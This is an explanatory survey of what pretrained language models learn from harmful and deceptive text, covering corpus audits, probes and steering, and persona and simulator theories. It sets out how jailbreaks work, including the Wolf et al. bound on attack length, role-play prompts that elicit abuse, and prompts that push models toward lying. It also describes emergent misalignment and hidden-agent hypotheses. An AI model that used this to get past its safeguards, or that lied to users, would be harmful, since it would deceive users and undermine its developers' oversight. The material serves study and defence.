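# Harmful and deceptive capacities of pretrained language models, and whether the same representations support normative behaviour

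## What a base model is and what the question asks

A base model is a large language model trained only to predict text. Its training data includes web pages, books, forum threads, papers and computer code, which contain abuse, fraud, propaganda and lies as well as people's judgments of them. Assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude start as base models and are trained further before release. Researchers want to know what a base model learns from the harmful and deceptive text, and whether the internal representations it forms from that text can also support behaviour that follows social and moral norms. The second question has several versions because people use "the same representations" to mean different things.

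### Pretraining, post-training and access

A model takes in text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. From the tokens so far it computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary as the next one. Pretraining adjusts the model's parameters, θ, so that the token that really came next gets more probability. For a text of T tokens, the quantity that training pushes down is the loss

L(θ) = −(1/T) Σₜ log p_θ(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

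The actual next token adds 0.69 to the sum if the model gave it a probability of 0.5, and 4.61 if the model gave it a probability of 0.01. The formula has no term for truth or decency, so it applies in the same way to a racist rant and to the reply that rebukes it.

A model must learn more than grammar to get this loss low. *The Persona Selection Model* (Marks, Lindsey and Olah, 2026) gives an example from the base model behind Claude Sonnet 4.5, Anthropic's assistant. The model completed a story in which Linda asks David to recommend her for a job that he secretly wants, and David writes her a lukewarm reference. A good continuation depends on what David wants and what Linda doesn't know, so a model that predicts such stories well has learned some of the abilities that deception requires.

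A false sentence from a base model may be an error, or it may be a faithful continuation of a text in which somebody errs or lies. *On the Methodological Pitfalls of Evaluating Base LLMs for Reasoning* (Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas, 2025) points out that pretraining rewards plausible text, and that plausible text is often wrong on purpose. A textbook, for example, may print a wrong answer in order to explain the error, and the paper reports finding such passages in an open pretraining corpus. A base model that continues "Answer:" with a wrong option may therefore be doing what it was trained to do. The paper is about reasoning, but the point also applies to honesty, since a false sentence doesn't by itself show that the model is lying or mistaken.

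Post-training turns the base model into an assistant. In instruction tuning, developers continue next-token prediction on pairs of requests and good responses, with markers around each speaker's turn, and compute the loss only on the response. In preference tuning, they show the model a better and a worse response to the same request and train it to raise the probability of the better one relative to the worse. Post-training makes the model worse at predicting text. *BehaviorBox* (2025), a comparison of older open models, found that perplexity, the exponential of the loss, was more than 4 points higher in the chat version of a 7-billion-parameter Llama model than in its base version.

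Few users now use base models directly. OpenAI's *davinci-002* page describes its GPT base models as "not trained with instruction following" and directs most customers elsewhere. OpenAI's *Deprecations* page listed 28 September 2026 as the shutdown date for davinci-002 and its smaller sibling, babbage-002. By November, the page no longer listed either model among upcoming retirements. Researchers instead work with open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download.

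A downloaded "base model" may have been trained on more than raw web text, though. Many developers add a midtraining phase between pretraining and post-training, and *Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (2025) notes that midtraining data often include text formatted as instructions. According to Arcee AI, most base releases contain instruction data or early alignment stages. An exception is the company's 398-billion-parameter *Trinity-Large-TrueBase*, released after 10 trillion tokens of pretraining with no instruction data. A moral distinction found in an ordinary base release could therefore come from instruction data or early alignment training rather than from raw web text.

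### Harmful, toxic, deceptive, normative

Harmful text is the broadest of the three bad categories. It includes abuse and threats, but also instructions for a fraud or a piece of propaganda. Toxic text is rude, hateful or abusive, and in practice what counts as toxic usually depends on an automatic classifier. A politely written scam email, for example, is harmful but not toxic.

Output is deceptive when it presents as true something that the model, or the character it is writing, represents as false. *Code World Model Preparedness Report* (2026), a safety assessment of a coding model, similarly counts output as dishonest when it contradicts knowledge stored in the model's parameters. Under either definition, identifying deception requires evidence of what the model represents as well as the output itself, which is why so much of this research looks inside models.

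*Reducing Non-Normative Text Generation from Language Models* (Peng, Li and colleagues, 2020) defines normative behaviour as behaviour that conforms to the norms of a stated group or society. It distinguishes breaking a norm from acting immorally. In a town with segregated buses, a passenger who takes a seat forbidden to them behaves non-normatively but is right to do so. The paper treats toxic language as a subset of the non-normative, since theft, for example, breaks a norm without involving rude words. It also notes that a sentence can quote toxic speech to condemn it, so judging the sentence word by word gives the wrong result.

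A few lines from an imaginary novel show how these categories differ: "'The well is clean,' Harker told the villagers. He had poisoned it himself that morning. Nobody in the valley ever did a wickeder thing." The passage contains no insult, so it isn't toxic. Harker deceives the villagers, but the novel doesn't deceive the reader. His act violates the village's norms, and the narrator upholds those norms by condemning it. A model that predicts the whole passage well has to handle the lie, the fact that contradicts it and the condemnation. A filter that removes the passage because it mentions a poisoning also removes the narrator's condemnation.

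### Capacity and propensity

A model that can write Harker's line has the capacity to produce a lie, meaning that it does so in at least some context. Propensity is how often a model produces something in a stated set of contexts. It is easy to demonstrate a base model's capacity for deceit by starting a con man's speech and letting the model continue. But this is very weak evidence of how an assistant built from that model will answer a question about a medicine.

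Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues (2026), in *Capabilities Ain't All You Need*, put the difference in mathematical form. They write a system's chance of success on a task that tests a capability as

P = σ(a(θ − b))

Here θ is the system's level of ability, b the difficulty of the task, a the sharpness of the transition, and σ the S-shaped logistic function, which runs from 0 to 1. More ability never hurts. For a propensity they use the product of two such curves,

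P ∝ σ(a(θ − b_l)) · σ(a(b_u − θ))

which is high only while θ lies between a lower limit b_l and an upper limit b_u. Their example is risk aversion, where too little makes an agent reckless and too much paralyses it. Avoidance of harmful text plausibly has the same shape. An assistant that will never describe a crime can't summarise Harker's novel or help a moderator sort complaints.

*PropensityBench* (2025) tested models acting as agents for unsafe choices and found that their general capability was largely decoupled from their propensity to make such choices. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) accordingly calls for separate assessments of dangerous capabilities and the propensity to use them. Propensity is harder to measure in base models. A base model continues whatever text it receives, so its rate of toxic output will differ widely between encyclopaedia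 articles and threads from a hate forum, and neither rate describes the model in general. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise single summary scores because they change with the mixture of test prompts.

### Reading and changing a model's internal activity

At every token, each layer of a model computes an activation vector h, a list of usually thousands of numbers. A representation is the pattern in these numbers that encodes a concept. Much of the work on harmful and normative behaviour assumes that many concepts correspond to directions in the space of activations, so that moving along a vector v means more or less of the concept. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) distinguishes a weak version of this assumption, that some concepts are approximately directions, from a strong version, that nearly all are. It also notes that in practice directions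 change across layers and languages. The weak version is enough for most of the experiments.

A probe is a simple classifier, usually linear, that a researcher trains on activations to test whether a concept can be read from them. Steering adds a multiple of a direction to the activations while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

The number α sets the strength, and a negative α pushes away from the concept.

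In a two-dimensional example, civil sentences have average activations of (0, 0) and toxic ones (3, 4). The vector from the civil average to the toxic average has length 5, so the unit vector in that direction is v = (0.6, 0.8). A new sentence with activation h = (4, 2) has a projection onto v of 4 × 0.6 + 2 × 0.8 = 4.0. A probe with its threshold at 2.5, the midpoint between the two averages along v, classifies the sentence as toxic. Steering with α = −3 changes the activation to h′ = (4 − 1.8, 2 − 2.4) = (2.2, −0.4). This lowers the projection to 1.0, so the same probe classifies the sentence as civil.

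Whether the model's output becomes more civil depends on how the later layers use h. Suppose they compute the score for an insult as the first coordinate alone. Steering then lowers the score from 4 to 2.2. If they instead use 0.8 times the first coordinate minus 0.6 times the second, the score is 2.0 both before and after steering, so the intervention has no effect even though the probe works. If they use half the first coordinate minus the second, the score rises from 0 to 1.5, and steering away from toxicity produces more insults. *Represented but misread* (Laubrock, 2026) cites such reversals in real models, where steering along a direction that discriminates a concept promoted the opposite behaviour.

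A sparse autoencoder relieves the researcher of choosing the concept in advance. It is a second network, which learns to rebuild each activation from a large stock of directions while using only a few at a time:

h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Here b is a fixed offset, the d's are directions, and nearly all of the strengths f are zero for any given token. Researchers then look at the texts on which a feature is active and give it a name, such as "insults". The name is their interpretation and needs to be tested.

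### Three readings of "the same representations"

On what might be called the one-axis reading, a single direction v encodes both a bad behaviour and its opposite. Abuse lies one way along v and civility the other, so a model that has learned to represent abuse has also learned to represent civility. This fits the standard assumption, set out in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026), that the projection onto a direction measures the strength of a concept and can be used both to detect the concept and to change it. To support the reading, a probe has to find the concept, and steering has to change behaviour in both directions. Steering away from the bad behaviour must also produce the right opposite. Subtracting deception from Harker might give an honest Harker, but it might also give one who changes the subject, which would not support the reading.

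Steering experiments can seem to show more than they do. Models pack many features into overlapping directions, and *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models* (2026) warns that a direction computed from a limited set of contrasting examples can also capture features that vary with the target. If the toxic examples were mostly slang and the civil ones mostly formal prose, subtracting v may just produce formal prose. *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis* (2026) goes further and argues that such directions reflect the model's distribution over possible answers, and that they match a concept only as far as the researcher's labels happen to match that distribution. If that is right, success on one data set is weak evidence for an axis of good and bad conduct.

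On the exposure reading, a model must learn from harmful text in order to recognise harm and avoid it. Probing a single model can't establish this, because the claim compares models trained on different text. Developers would have to pretrain one model with the harmful text and one without it, give both the same post-training, and test how well each recognises harm and how it behaves. *Physics of Language Models* (2026) refers back to an arithmetic experiment in which a model that saw only error-free solutions in pretraining did not learn to correct errors, and post-training came too late to teach it. This result is suggestive, but it is only an analogy. Harm differs from arithmetic in that people write about it at length without committing it, so a model could perhaps learn what fraud is from court reports without ever seeing a scam email. To show that exposure is necessary, experiments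 would therefore have to show both that removing harmful text makes a model worse at recognising or avoiding harm and that text describing harm can't make up for the loss.

The inheritance reading holds that a finished assistant's normative behaviour relies on concepts formed in pretraining, which post-training selects and connects to the assistant's answers. Two results give this reading some direct support. Marks and colleagues report that sparse autoencoders trained on a base model typically still work on its post-trained version. *The Assistant Axis* (2026) took a direction associated with the assistant's character from the post-trained versions of Gemma 2 27B and Llama 3.1 70B and added it to the base models. The base models then tended to complete sentences such as "My job is to" in the voice of helpful human characters.

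Other results limit how much of a released model's behaviour can be inherited from its base model. *The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (2026) studied how models in 29 families give way to a user's stated opinion. Base models also gave way, but the pattern of which items they gave way on bore almost no resemblance to the released models' pattern (the median score was 0.03, where 1 is a perfect match), so that pattern came from post-training. *Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that most post-trained models it examined lean towards harmless outcomes even when predicting the user's words, which is hard to explain if the assistant is just one of the many characters the base model can produce.

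Post-training can also leave a concept intact while changing how it affects the model's answers. Laubrock compared six open-weight base models with their post-trained versions. Probes could detect whether negated statements were true almost perfectly in all of them, yet several base models answered questions about those statements poorly, and post-training corrected the answers. Probes also did well at telling AI-written German texts from human ones, but post-training on average made the models' answers on that task worse. So even a perfect probe result in a base model is not enough to predict what the assistant will do.

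To show that an assistant inherited a representation from its base model, researchers would have to find a direction that represents a concept such as deception in the base model, find the same direction in the assistant, and show that changing it in the assistant affects whether the assistant follows a norm. Even if they succeeded repeatedly, those cases might not be typical. Marks and colleagues acknowledge that representations inherited from pretraining may be easier to interpret than ones created by post-training, in which case researchers will keep finding the inherited ones first.

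## Theoretical arguments from text prediction

A base model's training objective alone gives some reason to expect that the model will represent liars and bullies. The argument goes like this:

1. The authors of human text, and the characters in it, have beliefs, aims and habits that affect what they say.
2. A reader who knows those beliefs and aims can predict the next words better than a reader who doesn't.
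3. The text so far usually contains clues to them.
4. Training favours anything that improves prediction, so it pushes a model to pick up the clues and use them.
5. Some of the authors and characters are liars, bullies and propagandists, and the loss counts their words like anyone else's.

If this is right, a good enough predictor can continue a fraudster's email in the fraudster's voice. For the same reason it can continue the victim's complaint and the judge's sentencing remarks.

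The step about training is the doubtful one. Scam emails share many surface features, such as urgency and odd capital letters, and a model that learns these may predict scams quite well without representing an intention to defraud. The theorists differ in how much they claim about the training step.

### Authors inside the network

*Language Models as Agent Models* (Andreas, 2022) argues that language models sometimes form internal representations of an author's beliefs, desires and intentions, and that these representations affect what the models write.

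Andreas's first piece of evidence is a toy encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, A, a third believe a different set, B, and the rest believe everything in both sets, including the contradictions. He generated 10,000 articles of ten statements each and trained a small recurrent network on them without author labels. About a third of the articles the network produced were consistent with an A author and another third with a B author. A linear probe on the network's activations at the fifth token identified the type of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from the average internal state for A articles, it wrote as an A author 89% of the time.

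So the network had inferred something unlabelled, and the inference controlled its output. But the toy world makes this easy because it has only three kinds of author, whose beliefs are lists. Andreas also cites a 2017 experiment on real text, in which Radford and colleagues trained a network on 82 million Amazon reviews without the star ratings. The activity of a single neuron predicted whether a review was positive or negative with 92% accuracy, and setting that activity high or low changed the tone of the reviews the network generated. These networks are small and old, and expressing dislike of a product is very different from planning a fraud. Andreas says that the experiments show only limited aspects of belief and desire.

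He also denies that the encyclopedia network as a whole believes either A or B, since its articles contradict each other. Only the authors it imitates have consistent beliefs. If large models are like this, then many deceptive outputs contradict a character's belief rather than the model's, and it makes no sense to ask what the model "really" thinks.

### Simulators and role play

*Simulators*, an essay Janus posted to the forum LessWrong in September 2022, supplied the vocabulary that many people now use for this picture, in which the model is a simulator and the characters it produces are simulacra. Janus argues that OpenAI's GPT models don't seem to pursue any goal across all of their output, but that a prompt can make them produce a character who does. This holds, roughly, if training has produced a system that predicts text and has no other aim. Astral Codex Ten's January 2023 blog post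 *janus simulators* explains that earlier writers on AI safety had sorted future systems into agents that pursue goals unprompted, genies that carry out orders and oracles that answer questions. Janus's new claim was that language models were none of these.

Shanahan, McDonell and Reynolds (2023) later gave an academic version in *Role-Play with Large Language Models*. They compare a chatbot to someone playing twenty questions who never picks an object. The chatbot answers each question consistently with its earlier answers, and when the user gives up, it names an object that fits them all. If the user regenerates that last reply, the chatbot sometimes names a different object, which couldn't happen if it had settled on one at the start. Shanahan et al. think characters work the same way. The model keeps a range of possible characters that fit the conversation, and each new sentence narrows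 the range. Unlike Andreas, they take no position on whether the network represents these characters explicitly.

They apply this to false statements. A chatbot may make something up, play an honest character who has wrong information, or play a deceiver. For example, a model trained before the 2022 football World Cup may name France as champions while playing an honest character. Regenerating the answer many times should help to distinguish invention from honest error, because invented answers vary more widely. A deceiver's answers may also be stable, so the questioner has to change the context. For example, a chatbot playing a crooked car dealer can be expected to lie about the car's age to a buyer who knows only the mileage, and about the mileage to a buyer who knows only the age. A tester who plays both buyers can catch it. The paper proposes this test but reports no experiment that tries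 it.

Shanahan and colleagues conclude that a base model has no true voice that a jailbreak (a prompt that gets round a model's safeguards) could reveal. A jailbreak that produces abuse shows that the model can play an abusive character. They don't find this very comforting, because a user who sends money to a real bank account loses it even if the chatbot was only playing a swindler.

### A prompt as evidence about the speaker

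All of these accounts treat a prompt as evidence about who is speaking, and Bayes' rule shows how such evidence adds up. Let D be the hypothesis that the speaker is deceitful and H the hypothesis that the speaker is honest. Then

P(D | text) / P(H | text) = P(D) / P(H) × P(text | D) / P(text | H)

Suppose one speaker in a hundred is deceitful, so the prior odds of deceit are 1 to 99. The prompt contains five sentences, and a deceitful speaker is three times as likely as an honest one to produce each sentence, given the ones before it. Together, the five sentences multiply the odds by 3⁵ = 243, giving odds of 243 to 99. The probability that the speaker is deceitful rises from 1% to 243/342, or about 71%.

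The model's prediction of the next sentence depends on this probability. Suppose a deceitful speaker would tell a certain lie at this point with probability 0.6, while an honest speaker would say the same false thing by mistake with probability 0.01. Before the five sentences, the chance of the falsehood is 0.01 × 0.6 + 0.99 × 0.01, or about 1.6%. After them it is about 43%. The model's parameters are the same in both cases, so it already had the capacity to tell the lie, and the prompt changed its propensity to do so.

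The same rule applies when the evidence favours an honest speaker. If three more sentences follow, each three times as likely to come from an honest speaker as from a deceitful one, the odds of deceit drop to 243:2,673, a probability of about 8%. Had the first five sentences favoured honesty by the same factor, the odds of deceit would have fallen from 1:99 to 1:24,057.

Prompts can make real models more or less truthful. Andreas discusses results from TruthfulQA, a test by Lin, Hilton and Evans that uses questions whose most common answer on the internet is wrong. With an ordinary prompt, a model answered about 38% of the questions truthfully. A prompt that attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith" raised this to 58%, and a prompt full of conspiracy theories lowered it to under 20%. Neither prompt contained information about the test questions. These results are for models from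 around 2021. They match the direction that Bayes' rule predicts, but they do not show that the models perform the Bayesian calculation.

Most real text has more than one speaker, which complicates the calculation. In the invented novel about the poisoned well, Harker's lie is strong evidence about Harker but very weak evidence about the narrator, who condemns him. A good predictor has to attribute the evidence to the right person. If it does, a text full of crimes can still raise the probability that the narrator is decent.

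### The theorem of Wolf and colleagues

Wolf, Avnery and colleagues (2023), in *Fundamental Limitations of Alignment in Large Language Models*, turned this kind of reasoning into a theorem about jailbreaks. They give every sentence a score between −1 and +1 for some behaviour, such as politeness, and measure a model's behaviour by the expected score of its next sentence. They then assume that the probability the model gives to any text is a mixture of a badly behaved component and a well-behaved one:

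P = α P₋ + (1 − α) P₊

The theorem requires α, the weight of the bad component, to be greater than zero. The bad component's expected score must be no higher than some negative number γ, whatever the prompt. The two components must also stay distinguishable, meaning that in text sampled from P₋, each new sentence adds more than β, on average, to the logarithm of P₋/P₊, however long the text already is.

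Given all this, for any small ε there is a prompt that brings the expected score of the next sentence below γ + ε, and it needs no more than about

(1/β) × (log 1/α + log 1/ε + log 4)

sentences. The reason is the same as in the worked example. Each sentence multiplies the odds in favour of the bad component by roughly e^β, so even a very small α doesn't hold out for long. Take β = log 3, which corresponds to tripling the odds each time, and ε = 0.1. If the bad component starts with a weight of one in a million, about 16 sentences are enough. If it starts at one in a billion, the number is about 22. Training that makes bad behaviour a thousand times rarer has cost the attacker six sentences.

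The paper also covers some common defences, which force the attacker to write a longer prompt but, under its assumptions, do not make an attack impossible. A developer can put a well-behaved passage at the start of every conversation, and the attacker's prompt must grow in proportion to the length of that passage. The developer can also generate n answers and release only the best, which adds (log n)/β sentences to the prompt the attacker needs. In a conversation, the model's own polite replies count as evidence for the good component, so the attacker has to write more to outweigh them.

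To test the idea, Wolf and colleagues fine-tuned a copy of Llama 2 13B chat to be disagreeable and used it in place of P₋. Roughly three sentences sampled from this copy made the original chat model behave badly, close to what their fitted values predicted. They also estimated that β was about five times smaller in the pretrained model than in the chat model. They conjectured that post-training makes bad behaviour rarer but also easier to distinguish, and so easier to bring out with the right prompt.

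How far the theorem applies to real models depends on its assumptions. It treats a model as a mixture of components, one of which must behave badly after every possible prompt. Any training corpus can be divided into good and bad sources, but this doesn't guarantee such a component, because the bad sources also contain many civil sentences. A network also gives every string of words some tiny probability, but the theorem needs that probability to belong to a coherent bad speaker, and it may instead be scattered over nonsense. Wolf and colleagues couldn't extract components from a model, so they used a fine-tuned copy, and they leave to later work the question of whether real models decompose in this way.

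The requirement that β never fades may also fail, especially after post-training. A model could learn that a user's abuse is not evidence about the assistant's character. Both components would then give the abusive prompt about the same probability, β for such prompts would be close to zero, and the bound on the attack's length would be too large to be useful. The theorem also assumes that every sentence has a true score, and it guarantees only that the next sentence will be bad, while a sustained deception would require more. It deals with prompts given to a model with fixed parameters, so it doesn't rule out protection by a separate output filter or by steering. The theorem explains well why asking a chatbot to play a villain so often worked in 2023, but it assumes too much to prove that no assistant can ever be safe from prompts.

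### Recognising harm and being moved by it

The opening argument applies to norms as well as their violation. Forum moderators delete some posts and leave others, judges explain the sentences they impose, and novelists write disapproving narrators. To predict what these people write, a model has to distinguish the acts they condemn from those they don't. Someone who wants a model to avoid fraud has a reason to want it to represent fraud, because an assistant that can't tell a scam from a legitimate invoice will either help with both or refuse both.

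This is a good argument as far as it goes, but it doesn't show that a model will behave well. A competent swindler also knows what counts as fraud, and needs to know it to avoid looking like a swindler. Andreas describes a writer as having beliefs about the world, desires about how it should be, and intentions that come from both. Harker and his narrator share the belief that a certain sentence would deceive the villagers, but they want different things. A model that predicts both of them can use the same knowledge to write Harker's lie and the narrator's condemnation of it.

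The TruthfulQA results are a small example of this. The same model gave true answers to most of the questions in one voice and to fewer than a fifth in the other, so whatever it had learned about the truth didn't make it truthful. Either the prompt or post-training has to connect what a model has learned to how it behaves.

### Whether personas explain everything

Marks and colleagues at Anthropic think post-training makes the connection by selecting a character. According to their persona selection model, a model learns many personas in pretraining, and post-training refines one of them, the Assistant. The strictest version treats fine-tuning as another case of conditioning on evidence. Each training example is then evidence about the Assistant's character, and the hypotheses that predicted the example gain weight.

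This matters when a developer wants an assistant to keep its instructions secret. The developer could train it to say that it doesn't know the instructions, or that it can't share them. Both answers keep the secret, but the first is a lie. Marks and colleagues predict that training the assistant to give the first answer will make it more willing to lie in general, because a character who lies about this is more likely to lie about other things. They recommend training it to give the second.

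They say they are unsure how much of an assistant's behaviour the Assistant persona explains, and they describe a range of possibilities. At one end, the model is like an operating system or a physics engine. It runs the Assistant and has no aims of its own, so anyone who understands the Assistant's character understands the system. At the other end, the model has alien goals and wears the Assistant as a mask. AI researchers jokingly call this kind of model a shoggoth, after the shapeless monster of horror fiction. In between, post-training might create a simple mechanism that switches between personas to pursue a goal that no single persona has, such as keeping the user engaged. Or the model might be writing a story in which a helpful assistant slowly goes bad, although the assistant at the start of the story has no plan to do so.

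The switching mechanism complicates the study of deception. In one of their examples, a model has learned to imitate Alice, whose knowledge runs to 2025, and Bob, whose knowledge stops in 2020. Developers then train it to be well informed but to deny knowing anything about the 2024 Olympics. The model might learn to play a version of Alice who lies, or it might learn to play Bob, who sincerely doesn't know, whenever the Olympics come up. Both give the user the same false impression, but a probe that detects lying characters could miss the second case because Bob isn't lying.

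Marks and colleagues give two main reasons to expect that personas explain most of what assistants do. The first is that post-training may mostly draw out abilities the base model already has. The second is that once a network has learned to imitate goal-directed people, adapting that ability is probably easier than building a new one. But networks that start from random parameters have learned superhuman chess and Go through reinforcement learning (trial and error with rewards), without any human games to imitate. So training can produce goal-directed behaviour without a persona, and developers are doing more and more post-training. Marks and colleagues did not notice the persona account getting worse at predicting behaviour during 2025, when post-training grew a great deal. They describe this as an impression and say that it could change.

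The experiments they describe don't settle whether the model contains a hidden agent with goals of its own. Given a request with none of the usual chat formatting, Claude Opus 4.6 continued it as if it were a line in a programmer's notebook file, much as a base model would. This counts against a hidden agent with steady goals. In another test, the user's message says a coin flip will decide whether the model is asked to do a harmless sum about dice (heads) or write a program to poison a city's water (tails). Claude Sonnet 4.5, predicting the rest of the user's message, wrote "heads" 88% of the time and "tails" 1% of the time. Across 50 variants of the test, its base model was typically close to even. So post-training had changed how the model predicts the user's text as well as the Assistant's. A hidden agent with preferences would explain this, but so would a simulator in which the Assistant's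 traits have spread to the other characters.

Minder and colleagues found that fewer than 1% of the features in a post-trained model were new. Marks and colleagues, who cite this result, note that the new features often relate to things like refusing requests and responding to false information. These are central to normative behaviour, so the result may be weaker support for the persona account than it first appears.

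Another problem is that the persona account can accommodate a lot of evidence that seems to count against it. Assistants sometimes claim that 9.11 is larger than 9.9, contradict themselves about 3 + 5, or obey a harmful request because it includes a string of gibberish. No human character behaves like this. Marks and colleagues reply that the model is still trying to portray the Assistant but lacks the skill or has a bug. They may well be right in each case, but if human-like behaviour supports the account and other behaviour counts as a bug, it isn't clear what would refute it.

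Shanahan and colleagues were more cautious about trained assistants from the start. Their argument concerns base models, and they say that fine-tuning may break down the distinction between the simulator and its characters. *Simulacra as Conscious Exotica* (2024), a follow-up on role play, adds a different reason for caution, which is that an agent with a longer lifetime and a persistent memory might narrow the gap between playing a character with needs and desires and really having them.

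### What theory cannot settle

The prior odds of 1 to 99 and the factor of three in the worked example were made up. No theory supplies the real values, and without them the arguments predict the direction of an effect but not its size. For example, Marks and colleagues use personas to explain emergent misalignment, in which a model fine-tuned on code with hidden security holes becomes malicious in unrelated conversations. Someone who plants security holes is more likely than average to be malicious, so the direction makes sense. But careless programmers also write insecure code, and there are many of them. If the fine-tuned model had only become a sloppier programmer, the persona account could have explained that too. Predicting the actual result would have required knowing beforehand how strongly such code indicates malice and how strongly it indicates carelessness.

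Removing harmful text from a training corpus can likewise greatly reduce a model's propensity to deceive while barely reducing its capacity to do so. Suppose developers remove 99% of the deceitful documents and the model learns from the remainder just as well as before. The prior odds of a deceitful speaker fall about a hundredfold, and so does the rate of deceit in ordinary use. But an attacker whose sentences each triple the odds needs only four or five more sentences to make up the difference.

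Theory can't test the assumption that the model learns just as well. With so few examples left, the model might imitate deceivers badly, which would be welcome, but it might also fail to recognise them. Bayes' rule doesn't estimate either effect, so measuring them requires comparing trained models.

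## Harmful text in training corpora and in the output of base models

The argument from text prediction assumes that training corpora contain liars and bullies, but it doesn't include an estimate of how many. Several teams have tried to measure harmful text by running a classifier over a sample of web pages and reporting the share flagged. In the English corpora that outsiders can inspect, the share is usually between 2% and 4% of pages, though it depends a good deal on what counts as harmful and how often the classifier is wrong.

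### Counting harmful pages

In *Towards Safer Pretraining*, Mendu, Yenala and colleagues (2025) labelled 3 million web pages, a million each from Common Crawl, a public archive of raw web pages, and from C4 and FineWeb, two cleaned corpora built from such archives. They labelled each page Safe, Topical or Toxic for five kinds of harm: hate and violence, ideological harm such as health disinformation, sexual content, illegal activity and self-harm. The scheme separates pages that discuss harm (Topical) from pages that do harm (Toxic). For example, an IBM page about ethical hacking is Topical, while a guide to buying drugs on the dark web is Toxic. Politely written instructions for financial fraud also count as Toxic, because the label refers to harm rather than tone.

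| Corpus | Harmful pages | of which sexual | of which self-harm | Pages that only discuss harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common Crawl | 4.1% | 2.2% | 0.9% | 3.4% |
| C4 | 2.1% | 0.5% | 0.4% | 6.8% |
| FineWeb | 3.9% | 0.9% | 1.6% | 10.6% |

C4 and FineWeb were filtered for hateful and sexual keywords, and both have a smaller share of harmful sexual pages than the raw Common Crawl data. But harmful pages about self-harm, most of which concern extreme dieting or suicidal thoughts, are more common in FineWeb than in Common Crawl. A keyword filter does not catch a page that recommends starvation without using any of the listed words.

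Cleaning also removes many shopping pages and keeps more pages on news, health and law. As a result, C4 and FineWeb contain about three pages that discuss harm for every harmful page. This is relevant to the exposure reading, on which a model must learn from harmful text to recognise harm. If a developer removed every harmful page from FineWeb, about one in ten of the remaining pages would still discuss harm.

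In *RealToxicityPrompts*, Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues (2020) examined the training corpus of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 model, and an open replica of that corpus. Both consist of pages that Reddit users had linked to. They scored every document with Perspective API, a commercial classifier that estimates the probability that a comment is rude, disrespectful or unreasonable, and counted a score of 0.5 or more as toxic. By this measure 4.3% of GPT-2's corpus was toxic, compared with 2.1% of the replica, even though OpenAI had excluded a list of offensive Reddit communities from its corpus. GPT-2's corpus included at least 40,000 documents shared on The_Donald, a forum that Reddit had quarantined, and 4,000 shared on the banned forum WhiteRights.

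The two audits produced similar percentages, but the similarity means little because Gehman and colleagues counted rude language and Mendu and colleagues counted harmful intent.

Both audits count documents, but models are trained on tokens. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) proposes a "report card" for corpora that includes the number of harmful phrases per million tokens. If 2% of the pages in a trillion-token corpus are harmful, and they are about as long as other pages, they contain about 20 billion tokens. Even if the audits overestimate the share of harmful pages by a factor of ten, a base model trained on such a corpus is trained on about 2 billion tokens from harmful pages.

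These audits can't measure how much of that text is deceptive. A page claiming that a vaccine poisons the blood is a lie only if its author knows the claim is false, and a classifier has only the page as input. So the prior odds of a deceitful speaker, which the Bayesian account of prompting requires, are still unknown.

The leading companies mostly keep their training corpora closed to outsiders. Stranisci and Hardmeier (2025), in *What Are They Filtering Out?*, surveyed 55 technical reports to find out how developers remove harmful text. They listed ten models, including GPT-4, Claude and DeepSeek-V3, whose reports don't mention this filtering. They also found that developers now disclose less about their filters than they did a few years ago.

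### What the classifiers get wrong

Mendu and colleagues labelled their pages by giving GPT-4o a long prompt, and checked the labels against 491 pages that two experts had labelled by hand. GPT-4o flagged 79% of the pages that the experts considered harmful, and the experts considered 87% of the flagged pages harmful. For hate and violence the figures were lower, at 61% and 73%. Mendu and colleagues attribute this to pages that report a hateful statement or a violent incident without endorsing it. So the errors are concentrated in the pages from which a model might learn that such acts are wrong.

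The figure of 87% would probably be lower in a real crawl, because the experts' sample was deliberately rich in harmful pages. Suppose a classifier catches 79% of harmful pages and wrongly flags 1% of harmless ones. In a sample where a third of the pages are harmful, about 98% of its flags are correct. In a crawl where 3% are harmful, it flags 2.4% of all pages correctly and 1% wrongly, so only 71% of its flags are correct. The estimated share of harmful pages, 3.3%, is still close to the true 3% because the false alarms roughly offset the misses. An audit can therefore get the total about right while misclassifying many pages, but a filter that deletes the flagged pages would remove harmless ones and leave harmful ones in.

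The choice of model also affects the count. With the same prompt, Google's open model Gemma 2 27B identified only 23% of the harmful pages in the test set, so an audit that used it would have reported far fewer harmful pages on the web. Mendu and colleagues had tuned the prompt on GPT-4o, which partly explains the gap.

Stranisci and Hardmeier compared seven filters on samples of Common Crawl text that mentions identifiable people. Three were toxicity classifiers, which flagged between 459 and 2,649 sentences each. One of the three had been used for Dolma, an open corpus, and another for the Pile, an older one. The Pile's classifier flagged only 36% of the sentences that Dolma's flagged. Two word lists also differed, with one matching mostly pornography and the other mostly racist and misogynistic terms. The second list's five most frequent matches included "married to".

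Some developers rely on quality filters, which keep pages that resemble a trusted source. These filters were poor at removing harmful text. One that favoured text resembling Wikipedia removed 15% of all sentences but less than 10% of those that the other filters had flagged as harmful. Another that favoured pages popular on Reddit removed 45% of all sentences but only 31% of the flagged ones, so the flagged share of the corpus grew by about a quarter.

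The filters aimed at harmful text also removed mentions of women more often than mentions of men. The word list behind C4 removed 4.2% of mentions of Western women and 2.3% of those of Western men. Pornography accounts for some of the gap, since "pornographic actor" was the most common occupation among the Western women whose mentions the filters flagged. The results are weak evidence about ordinary people, because the method only finds people who have a Wikidata entry.

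Toxicity classifiers can also mistake a dialect for abuse. Gehman and colleagues cite two 2019 studies, by Sap and colleagues and by Davidson and colleagues, in which detectors overestimated the toxicity of text in African American English. Other studies they cite found the same problem with sentences that mention a minority identity, such as "I'm a gay man". Gehman and colleagues think this happens partly because the detectors rely on individual words. They warn that filtering a corpus with Perspective API could remove text by African American authors and make the resulting model worse at handling text by people who aren't white. Stranisci and Hardmeier didn't test dialects, but they describe Dolma's makers as an exception because they checked their classifier on several English dialects.

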